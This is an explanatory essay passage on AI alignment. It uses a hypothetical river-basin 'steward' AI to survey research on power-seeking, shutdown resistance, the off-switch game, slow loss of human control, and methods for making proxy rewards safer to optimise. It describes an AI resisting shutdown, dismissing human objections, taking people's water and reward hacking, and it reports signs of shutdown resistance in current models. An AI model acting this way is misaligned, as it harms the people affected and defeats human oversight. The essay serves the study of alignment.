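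Alexander Turner and colleagues gave Omohundro's idea a mathematical form in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a simplified version, an agent that lets itself be switched off can reach only one of ten possible final outcomes, while an agent that stays on can choose among the other nine. If we rank the ten outcomes at random, there is a nine in ten chance that the agent must stay on to reach the best one. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open in this way.

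Their result covers optimal policies for goals drawn from a broad range, but real training produces neither optimal policies nor random goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the general argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) and found that agents with randomly chosen desires would be somewhat biased towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave more options open later. He judged that these biases at best weakly support predictions of catastrophe.

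We know the steward's goal, so we don't need to reason about random goals. Its incentive to resist depends on how far the index would fall without it. If human managers would keep the marshes nearly as stable, it gains little by resisting. A steward that optimises only the current month's index also has little reason to resist a switch next year. The incentive is strong when the steward plans far ahead and manages the rivers much better than anyone else could, which are the qualities that would make people want to use it.

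There is little direct evidence. Neth mentions some signs that current language models resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

### The off-switch game

A steward that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models this with a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know how good a possible action is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to decide.

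Suppose the steward plans to divert a stream and estimates that the value to people is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 10. If it asks, people approve whenever the value is positive, which happens 60% of the time with an average value of 30. Otherwise they refuse and nothing happens. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.6 × 30 = 18, so it is better to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never does worse by deferring if the human always chooses correctly, and that it does strictly better if it is also uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

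*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows what happens when the AI sometimes receives a wrong answer, which may be because it mishears a yes as a no or because people lie or deceive themselves about what they want. The first two rows of the table use the ranges from the paper's example of an assistant that books a hotel, and the third extends the pattern.

| What the steward thinks the plan is worth | Value of acting | Value of asking, if answers are never wrong | Error rate above which it stops asking |
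|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

A very unsure steward keeps asking even if nearly a third of the answers are wrong, but one that is 99% sure stops asking if more than about one answer in 10,000 is wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the compatible result that, when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

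Neth accepts that an AI can reasonably ignore people who are probably mistaken if its initial beliefs about their preferences are reasonable. But designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and the right initial beliefs are presumably just as hard to write down. A steward that started 99% sure that people would trade their farms for clear rivers would dismiss their protests as mistakes.

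Neth also distinguishes deferring to people from learning from them. Even this confident steward would want to hear people's answer, provided it could then do as it liked. Some agents would not want the answer at all. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could mislead, and no real system can guarantee exact updating because the computation is too hard.

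MIRI has raised a related objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Uncertainty helps if the right answer is among the possibilities the AI takes seriously. The steward might ask every village whether to plant reeds or willows and never consider that the villagers want the water.

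None of these results shows that deference is rare. Neth allows that an AI might defer most of the time, but argues that nobody has proved it always will. Deferring most of the time may be enough for a decision that people can reverse next week, but not for draining an aquifer. The game also gives no reason to expect deference from a steward with a fixed index, which has no uncertainty about its objective for people to resolve.

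### Slow failure

A steward that sees intervention coming may prevent it, but *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slower failure that needs no resistance. In this scenario, AI makes people much better at getting what they can measure. Reported crime falls, but actual crime may not. People grow richer on paper while losing real control over what happens. For a while they notice when the measures diverge from what they want and fix them, but the world becomes too complicated for them to follow, and they judge the fixes by measurements too.

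Suppose the designers have added income and life satisfaction to the steward's index. All three figures rise every year, but nobody tracks the area of farmland that villages control, which falls by 2% a year. Harvests vary by more than that with the weather, so no single year looks alarming. After thirty years, the villages have lost 45% of that land, and the last people who knew how to run the sluices by hand have retired without the children having learned.

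In a sudden failure, everyone knows something is wrong because the taps run dry, but they may no longer have the power to act. In Christiano's version, people may keep that power for decades without seeing a reason to use it. Switching off the steward would also cause more disruption each year, because fewer people could do its work.

His account is a scenario, and he gives no measurements of how fast such a decline would go. People have other ways to detect trouble than official figures. They complain, vote, move away and compare their lives with their grandparents'. The scenario is most convincing for losses that take longer than a generation, because someone who grew up without village farmland may not miss it.

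### What would become of people

If nobody corrected the steward, people's fate would depend on how they affected its index. It might remove them as a disturbance, keep a small number because they were useful, or leave them alone because removing them would take too many resources.

Even a steward that gives people no value could lose reward by removing them. If everyone in a river basin left within a month, untended dams would overflow and abandoned fields would burn, which would lower the stability index. Suppose the steward loses 50 points in total this way, then gains 0.1 points a month forever from the absence of people. With the discount factor γ from the reward formula, the gain is worth 0.1/(1 − γ). That is 10 points if γ is 0.99 a month, so the steward leaves people where they are, but 100 points if γ is 0.999, so it removes them. The designers might have chosen γ to make training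 run smoothly. A patient steward could also avoid most of the loss by shrinking the population gradually, as Russell's climate system did.

If some people help an ecosystem but additional people would harm it, the likely outcome is a small managed population. If 500 villagers can clear all the ditches in a marsh, a 501st would use water without helping the marsh recover. The steward would keep 500, for as long as it needed their labour.

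Some people hope that an AI that cares about nature would protect human beings as part of it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, mainly because they think AI would end up with strange desires of its own rather than a humanlike wish to conserve. But even a humanlike wish might not help. People rally to save pandas while the giant earwig dies out unnoticed, and many would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Given the technology, they might alter flies whose larvae eat their way through living animals. An AI with a similarly mixed attitude could preserve human beings but remove their loneliness, or their music.

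A modified form of this argument applies to the steward. Its index does not penalise loneliness, but it does give higher scores to things that vary little. People who never migrate, riot or have large families would score better than people as they are. On the other hand, the analogy with human conservation is less bleak than Yudkowsky and Soares make it. People have also set aside large areas of land for animals they will never see and have no use for, so their mixed motives can include kindness.

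The best case for optimism begins with trade. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs with goals unlike ours to work mostly within existing institutions. They would seek legal rights, take jobs and buy what they want, because both sides gain from exchange and seizing things by force wastes resources. A steward that wanted a farmer's water would then pay for it, and the farmer would sell only if the price left her better off. This works if the steward starts with only its labour. But the steward in the thought experiment already controls the water, so it doesn't need to buy any, and the farmer has little else that it wants.

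A second argument for optimism depends on the steward giving people at least a little weight, which is plausible if its developers built it from a language model trained on human writing. In the earlier two-good example, stability E and flourishing H compete for 20 units of resources, and H is 3.32 in the best state. A steward that weighs people a tenth as heavily as stability settles at H = 0.86, which is a poor life but above the minimum of 0. If the steward's skill then increases the resources a hundredfold, H rises to 7.5 at the same weighting, more than twice its value in the original best state.

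A capable AI that cared about people only slightly could therefore be good for them, as long as it could expand the supply of what everyone needs. Fresh water is a hard case, but with enough abundant energy the steward could desalinate enough seawater to fill every marsh and supply every town. If the AI gives people exactly zero weight, as a pure stability index does, H stays at 0 however large the resources become.

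## Ways to make a proxy safer to optimise

The steward's designers can try to make the stability index safer to optimise without fully describing human flourishing. They can add limits to the index, revise it as the valley changes, penalise the steward for side effects, keep its actions close to what human managers do, or have it treat the index as evidence of what the designers want. Each method requires information that the designers may not have, and most sacrifice some of the benefit they hoped for.

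### Minimum levels and target ranges

In the example where stability E and flourishing H draw on the same 20 units of resources, a steward that maximises E alone leaves H at 0 and true utility at 4.25. Suppose the designers require H to be at least 3. Meeting this requirement takes 8 units, so E can reach about 3.58, and true utility is 6.58. The highest possible true utility is 6.64, so this crude rule recovers nearly all of the utility lost by maximising E alone.

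The rule doesn't have to be precise, because true utility is still 6.00 with a minimum of either 2 or 4. A minimum above 4.25 would be impossible to meet, and the designers would have to decide in advance what the steward should do in that case.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, such a rule raises the lower bound of H from 0 to 3. Their first theorem still applies, so H ends up at the bound. If the steward's skill doubled the resources to 40 units, E would rise to 5 and H would stay at 3.

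The theorem also applies to anything the designers forgot. Let V be village life, a third good that no survey measures, and let the limit be 2^E + 2^H + 2^V ≤ 20. With H held at 3, the steward drives V to its lower bound of 0 and raises E to 3.46. If V could fall to −5, the steward would lower it that far to gain another 0.12 of stability. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward function to specifying constraints and weights. The shift helps with water and food, because the designers know that people need both and roughly how much.

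The designers could also give the steward a target for E instead of having it maximise E. If it only has to keep E near 3.5, it needs about 11.3 units of water and gains nothing by taking the remaining 8.7 from people. But rainfall varies, so the steward can't be certain of staying on target. It could raise its chance from 99% to 99.9% by storing the towns' water as a reserve, and then look for a way to reach 99.99%. To remove this incentive, the designers would have to count every chance above, say, 95% as equally good.

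Target ranges work only if the AI keeps to them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten trials of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the models saw a reward, which fell when a quantity went too far above its target. In one trial with two quantities to keep on target, GPT-4o mini added ever larger amounts to one of them from step 31, and by step 99 that quantity was 10,984 units too high. The models mostly succeeded when they had a single target.

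Another of their tasks had two goals with diminishing returns and a limit on total consumption per step. An explicit hint to balance the goals improved results markedly, but it didn't always work. In one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini began with a split of 5 and 5, moved to 0 and 10 by the sixth step, and stayed there.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that developers may train models on plain sums of several scores. A plain sum rates 10 + 0 as highly as 5 + 5, while a sum of square roots gives 3.2 for the lopsided split and 4.5 for the even one. They didn't test this explanation. The steward's designers could easily avoid a plain sum by scoring each good on a curve that flattens as it rises, so that improving the most neglected good always adds the most to the total.

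Developers have made similar changes to how they train language models. Wang and colleagues describe methods that replace one overall score with separate ratings, written rubrics or checklists for each instruction, and others that treat harmlessness as a constraint instead of adding it to helpfulness. Although a checklist covers only what its author thought of, they report that checklists substantially improve how reliably models follow instructions.

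### Revising the proxy as the valley changes

An index can be right at first and wrong later. Suppose farmers have drained most of a valley's marshes, so that E is 2 and H is 4. These levels use 4 and 16 units of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is how much true utility rises per unit of resources spent on that feature. In this valley, stability is four times as sensitive as flourishing, so E is a good thing to maximise. As the steward restores marshes, true utility climbs from 6.00 to 6.64. At that point E and H are both 3.32 and equally sensitive. If the steward continues to maximise E, true utility falls to 4.25.

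Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, within some neighbourhood of the starting state, any change that raises a well-chosen proxy also raises true utility. The designers build this proxy from the features to which true utility is most sensitive, and score them by true utility with everything else fixed at its present level. If the designers check often enough that the AI can't leave the neighbourhood between checks, they can choose a new proxy each time and continue to raise true utility.

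The proof assumes an *efficient* AI, one that lowers an omitted feature only to spend the freed resources on the proxy. Without that assumption, the AI might drain a lake for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only strategy with a guaranteed result is to switch it off immediately. The proof also assumes that the AI doesn't interfere when people change its objective, but an AI that plans ahead would have reason to interfere.

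A further result guarantees the best outcome instead of just an improvement. At each check, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive features, and the AI must hold all others constant. Suppose stability, health and village life have 2, 8 and 10 units of resources. The steward first trades between stability and village life until each has 6. Health, with 8, is now the least sensitive, so the next trade moves a unit from health to stability. Repeated trades bring all three towards 6.67 units. If true utility is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of these amounts, the first trade raises it from 7.32 to 8.17, and the maximum is 8.21.

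Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements this method needs. Any feature might become the most or least sensitive, so the designers must be able to measure all of them. They must also measure true utility to calculate sensitivity, and the steward must be able to observe a feature to hold it constant. Neth adds that the result depends on compactness, the condition he rejects.

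Neth's objection defeats the guarantee of reaching the best state. It is less damaging to the practice of revising an index, because people often know which good is scarcest without measuring anything. Residents of a town with dry taps, for example, already know that water matters more than another hectare of marsh. Neth accepts that changing the proxy sometimes avoids the harm. He also considers using several proxies at once and checking that all of them rise. This helps when their errors differ, but they might all omit the same thing, such as village life.

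For language models, developers can update the reward model while they train the policy. According to Wang and colleagues, this helps correct an outdated proxy, but the two models can settle on the same mistakes. Systems that relied entirely on their own reward signals often failed to become reliable judges, so the process still needs fresh human preferences. The steward's designers would likewise have to keep asking villagers for their preferences, and couldn't leave the revisions to a second AI.

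### Charging for side effects

If the steward could leave everything outside its index unchanged, the designers wouldn't need to list what matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this would work in their model, because when the omitted features stay constant, a gain in a suitably defined proxy is an equal gain in true utility. With H held at 3, the steward would raise E to 3.58, the same result as with the minimum. But it is hard to define "unchanged" for features that nobody has listed.

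*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an action according to how many future states it puts out of reach, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. Suppose a valley could become farmland, marsh, a town or a mixture. If the steward builds a sluice that people can open again, all four remain possible and the penalty is close to zero. If it pumps an aquifer until the ground collapses and only the marsh remains possible, the penalty is three quarters of the maximum. The full version also counts a state as partly lost if the action makes it take longer to reach.

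*Attainable utility preservation*, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a set of auxiliary goals in place of states. For each goal, it compares how well the AI could pursue the goal after an action with how well it could after doing nothing, and penalises the difference in either direction. Suppose a diversion would raise the index by 30, raise the steward's ability to fill a reservoir from 50 to 70, and lower its ability to irrigate fields from 40 to 10. The changes in ability total 50. If the designers subtract half a point per unit of change, the diversion scores 30 − 25 = 5 and the steward goes ahead. If they subtract a full point, it scores 30 − 50 = −20 and the steward does nothing. The method penalises gains as well as losses because an AI that collects new powers is risky even if it hasn't used them.

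Turner's team found that randomly generated auxiliary goals could prevent several kinds of damage in small simulated worlds, so designers might not need to know what people value. But both methods depend on how the steward represents the world. If its model records water levels but not where people live, neither method can detect that a village has been emptied.

Choosing the baseline is also difficult. If the designers use the valley's starting state, they penalise the steward for every later change, including births, new schools and the natural movement of a river, which gives it a reason to prevent them. If they use the state the valley would have reached without the steward, they penalise it for the lasting benefits it brings. Suppose the steward saves a town from a flood. The town would have been under water in the baseline, so the steward could reduce its penalty by flooding the town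 afterwards. Researchers call this *offsetting*.

The designers can avoid offsetting by comparing each action with what would happen if the steward did nothing at that moment. The steward then has no reason to flood the town it saved, but it also has no reason to undo its own damage, since repairs change the valley too. The comparison can also miss delayed harm unless the steward simulates what happens after each action. And once the steward operates the dams, "doing nothing" might mean leaving the gates shut through a storm.

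Side-effect penalties suit an AI with a narrow job, such as a robot that should fetch a box without breaking a vase. But the steward's job is to change how a region uses its land and water, so a penalty strong enough to stop it from emptying a village might also stop it from restoring a marsh.

### Staying near known behaviour

The designers could limit how far the steward departs from what human managers do, since people have run river basins for centuries without cutting off every town. A *quantiliser*, an idea from Jessica Taylor of MIRI, is one way to do this. It takes a base distribution, such as the plans that human engineers tend to draw up, ranks the plans by the index and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that must make money on the stock market and whose goal takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

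The steward from the earlier example has 100 equally likely plans. Fifty do nothing (index score 0, true value 0), 49 restore wetlands (score 1, value 1) and one takes the towns' water (score 2, value −1). The 49 wetland plans tie, and the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among tied options in proportion to their original chances.

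| Share of plans kept (q) | Chance of taking the towns' water | Average index score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 2% | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 100% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

An AI can choose at random from the top fraction q of the plans engineers would propose, ranked by the proxy. No plan is then more than 1/q times as likely to be chosen as it was to be proposed. If q is 10%, a plan that engineers would propose once in a million times has at most a one in 100,000 chance of being chosen. The designers need to know that engineers rarely propose dangerous plans, but not which plans are dangerous.

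The guarantee weakens over a series of decisions. If a disaster requires an unusual choice in each of twelve successive months, a steward that keeps the top half of the options every month can make the disaster up to 4,096 (2¹²) times as likely. Choosing a plan for the whole year avoids this but leaves the steward less able to respond to the weather.

*Embedded Agency* calls quantilisation risky because lowering q raises the risk while seeming to improve performance, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the table, the average index score rises at every step, even when true value falls. A quantiliser also has no special reason to preserve its restraint when it modifies itself or builds other agents. For example, a steward that picks a plan like "write better software for the dams" could end up with software that maximises the index. How to train a quantiliser is also an open problem,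 according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

Developers of language models use a related method when they train a model on human feedback. They subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original model, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues asked when such a penalty protects the true objective and which form works best.

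They argue that a proxy seems reasonable because it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, produces. If that correlation is r, and r is above zero, the proxy is *r-correlated*. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is much less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, which counts any case where the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders. A steward that improved people's lives compared with the base policy, but by less than it could have, wouldn't be reward hacking under this definition.

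A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of time it spends in each situation and taking each action there, with later times counting for less. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. The term χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. It is the average, over the time the new policy spends in each situation, of how many times more common that situation has become, minus one. The bound requires that the new policy never enters a situation that the base policy never reaches.

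Suppose the index has a correlation of 0.8 with people's welfare under human managers, and towns lack water 1% of the time. If the steward raises this to 2% and otherwise keeps the mix of situations the same, χ² is about 0.01, and the bound guarantees that people benefit if the index rises by more than 0.06 standard deviations. If the steward instead raises it to 50%, χ² is about 24, and the index must rise by almost three standard deviations to guarantee any benefit.

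The chi-squared divergence penalises an AI much more heavily than the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence for making rare situations common. If human managers had let towns go dry 0.01% of the time rather than 1%, a steward that did so half the time would have a χ² of about 2,500 instead of 24. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence would rise only from 1.6 to 3.9.

Penalising occupancy also catches harm that builds up gradually. In one simulation, a policy gave a diabetic patient only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy did, so its actions looked similar. But the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. A steward that released 1% too little water every day could look normal on any given day while a lake dried out.

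Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on a language model and in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators from the earlier research on misspecified rewards. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
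|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Training without a penalty made every policy much worse than the one it started from, while training with the occupancy penalty made every policy better. For a chatbot that gives single answers, penalising occupancy is the same as penalising actions, so the language model's small improvement comes only from using the chi-squared divergence. The language model's true reward was itself the score of a larger reward model, which the researchers didn't train on directly because they had found that strong optimisation could exploit it too.

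These are the best results across several penalty strengths, and the researchers identified the best strength by looking at the true reward, which the steward's designers couldn't do. The designers could instead use the theorem to choose a strength based on r, which they could estimate by comparing past index values with surveys of well-being. Those surveys would also leave out village life, so the estimate of r would probably be too high and the penalty too weak.

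### Stopping in time

Marklund and colleagues proved that a flawed proxy can be useful if the AI doesn't pursue it too hard, so the designers might try what Neth calls "chill optimization". They build the best index they can, let the steward maximise it, and stop the steward when true utility starts to fall. They then look for a better index and repeat. They only need to know whether life is getting better or worse, which takes much less information than measuring true utility in full.

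A delay in the welfare figures can erase the benefit. In the two-good example, the steward first raises true utility from 6.00 to 6.58 by using spare resources, then starts taking from people. Suppose H falls by 0.5 a year and the figures arrive two years late. When the designers first see a decline, H is already 2 and true utility is back at 6.00. They could return the water at that point but not refill a drained aquifer.

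Neth also points out that people would have to work out why life was getting worse. A drought could lower welfare even while the steward was helping, and a good harvest could hide harm the steward was causing. Laws and institutions might keep it running even after everyone could see the problem. He finds the strategy plausible for public policy, and for AI if the system lets people switch it off.

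Researchers have looked for warning signs that appear before the quality of a language model's output drops. Wang and colleagues describe methods that track outliers in the reward model's internal representations, or a sharp loss of "energy" in the policy's final layer, which indicates that the model is ignoring the user's request in favour of a high-scoring template. Such signals could warn the designers earlier than a survey. But they detect a model that has stopped attending to its input, so they could miss a steward that takes the towns' water while attending closely to the valley.

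Another option is to limit how far ahead the AI plans. Wang and colleagues mention a method called MONA, which optimises only over a short horizon but adds approval from an overseer who considers later effects. Under MONA, each of the steward's monthly plans would need to look good to engineers before anyone knew its results, and the steward would gain nothing from a scheme whose benefits came only years later. But it would also miss good long-term plans that the engineers didn't understand.

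### Treating the index as evidence

The steward could try to work out why its designers chose the index. In *inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the AI assumes that its designers wrote a reward function that worked well in the situations they had in mind. It then infers which true goals would have led them to write that function, and treats its objective as uncertain wherever a new situation differs from those.

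Suppose the designers tested the index in the valley with 100 units of water, and considered only plans that send 20 to 50 units to the wetlands. The steward thinks three goals are equally likely to begin with: people value only wetlands (√w), only water for homes and farms (√h), or both (√w + √h). In the tests, maximising the index sent 50 units to the wetlands. This was the best available result for someone who values wetlands or both, and the worst for someone who values only household water. Let the chance that the designers would choose the index be 90% under each of the goals that include wetlands and 10% under the goal that doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities become

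- only wetlands: 0.9/1.9, or about 47%
- both: 0.9/1.9, or about 47%
- only homes and farms: 0.1/1.9, or about 5%

The index was strong evidence that the designers care about wetlands, but no evidence about whether they also care about household water, because they never had to choose between the two in the tests. The steward's expected utility is now about 0.95√w + 0.53√h, which is highest when wetlands get 76 units and people get 24. If people value both, this split gives a true utility of 13.6, compared with 10.0 for maximising the index and 14.1 for the best split.

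A cautious steward could do better by working out how much better or worse each plan is than the tested 50–50 split under each of the two likely goals, then choosing the plan whose worse result is best. Sending more water to the wetlands is worse than the tested split if people value both, and sending less is worse if they value only wetlands, so the steward keeps the 50–50 split. If the steward instead looked only at each plan's lowest utility, it would send all the water to the wetlands, because the wetlands-only goal always gives the lower number.

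The steward could also ask the villagers what they want. In *assistance games*, a human and an AI share the same reward function, but only the human knows what it is, so the AI has a reason to learn from what the human says and does. The off-switch game is a small example. If the villagers' answer would reveal the true goal with certainty, planning to ask would raise the steward's expected utility from 10.8 to 12.0, as calculated before it hears the answer. It should therefore ask unless the delay would reduce expected utility by more than about 1.1.

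Both approaches need a list of possible goals and a model of how people choose. If "both" were missing from the list above, the steward would become 90% confident that people value only wetlands and would leave people about one unit of water. The inference also assumes that the designers tested the index carefully. If they picked it because a ministry already published it, their choice reveals less about their values than the steward thinks.

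A minimum or a drift penalty has a fixed strength, but a steward that treats the index as evidence becomes more cautious in unfamiliar conditions, where the designers' tests gave it no information. This added caution helps a lot if the steward's list of goals is good, but it doesn't help if the list omits things people would miss.

### What the limits cost

The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues give some idea of how much benefit is lost by limiting a policy. Training on the true reward shows roughly how much improvement over the base policy was possible. The policy with the occupancy penalty achieved 84% of that improvement in the traffic task, 86% in the insulin task, and 11% in the pandemic task. In the pandemic task, the base policy was far from the best one, so staying near it ruled out most of the possible improvement. A steward that must behave much like human managers would similarly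 help least where their methods work worst.

Minimum levels can sacrifice much less true utility. In the two-good example, a steward that starts with E and H at 3 could raise true utility by at most 0.64, and requiring H to stay at or above 3 still allows a gain of 0.58. The main weakness of minimum levels is that they don't protect goods the designers forget to list. Adding a drift penalty gives those goods some protection, as long as human managers rarely destroyed them. Wang and colleagues also recommend combining methods, because weaker optimisation doesn't repair a bad reward and a reshaped reward can still fail under strong optimisation.

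How much benefit the designers should give up depends on what would happen without the steward. Suppose an unlimited steward either reaches the best state, with a true utility of 6.64, or ruins people's lives and ends at −0.68, as in the example where H can fall to −5. If the valley would otherwise stay at 6.00, switching the steward on is worthwhile only if the chance of ruin is below about 9%. If the valley would otherwise decline to 2, the designers could accept a chance of up to 63%. Designers who expect an ecological collapse have the strongest reason to loosen the limits, but if their forecast is too pessimistic, they could accept a risk they would otherwise refuse.
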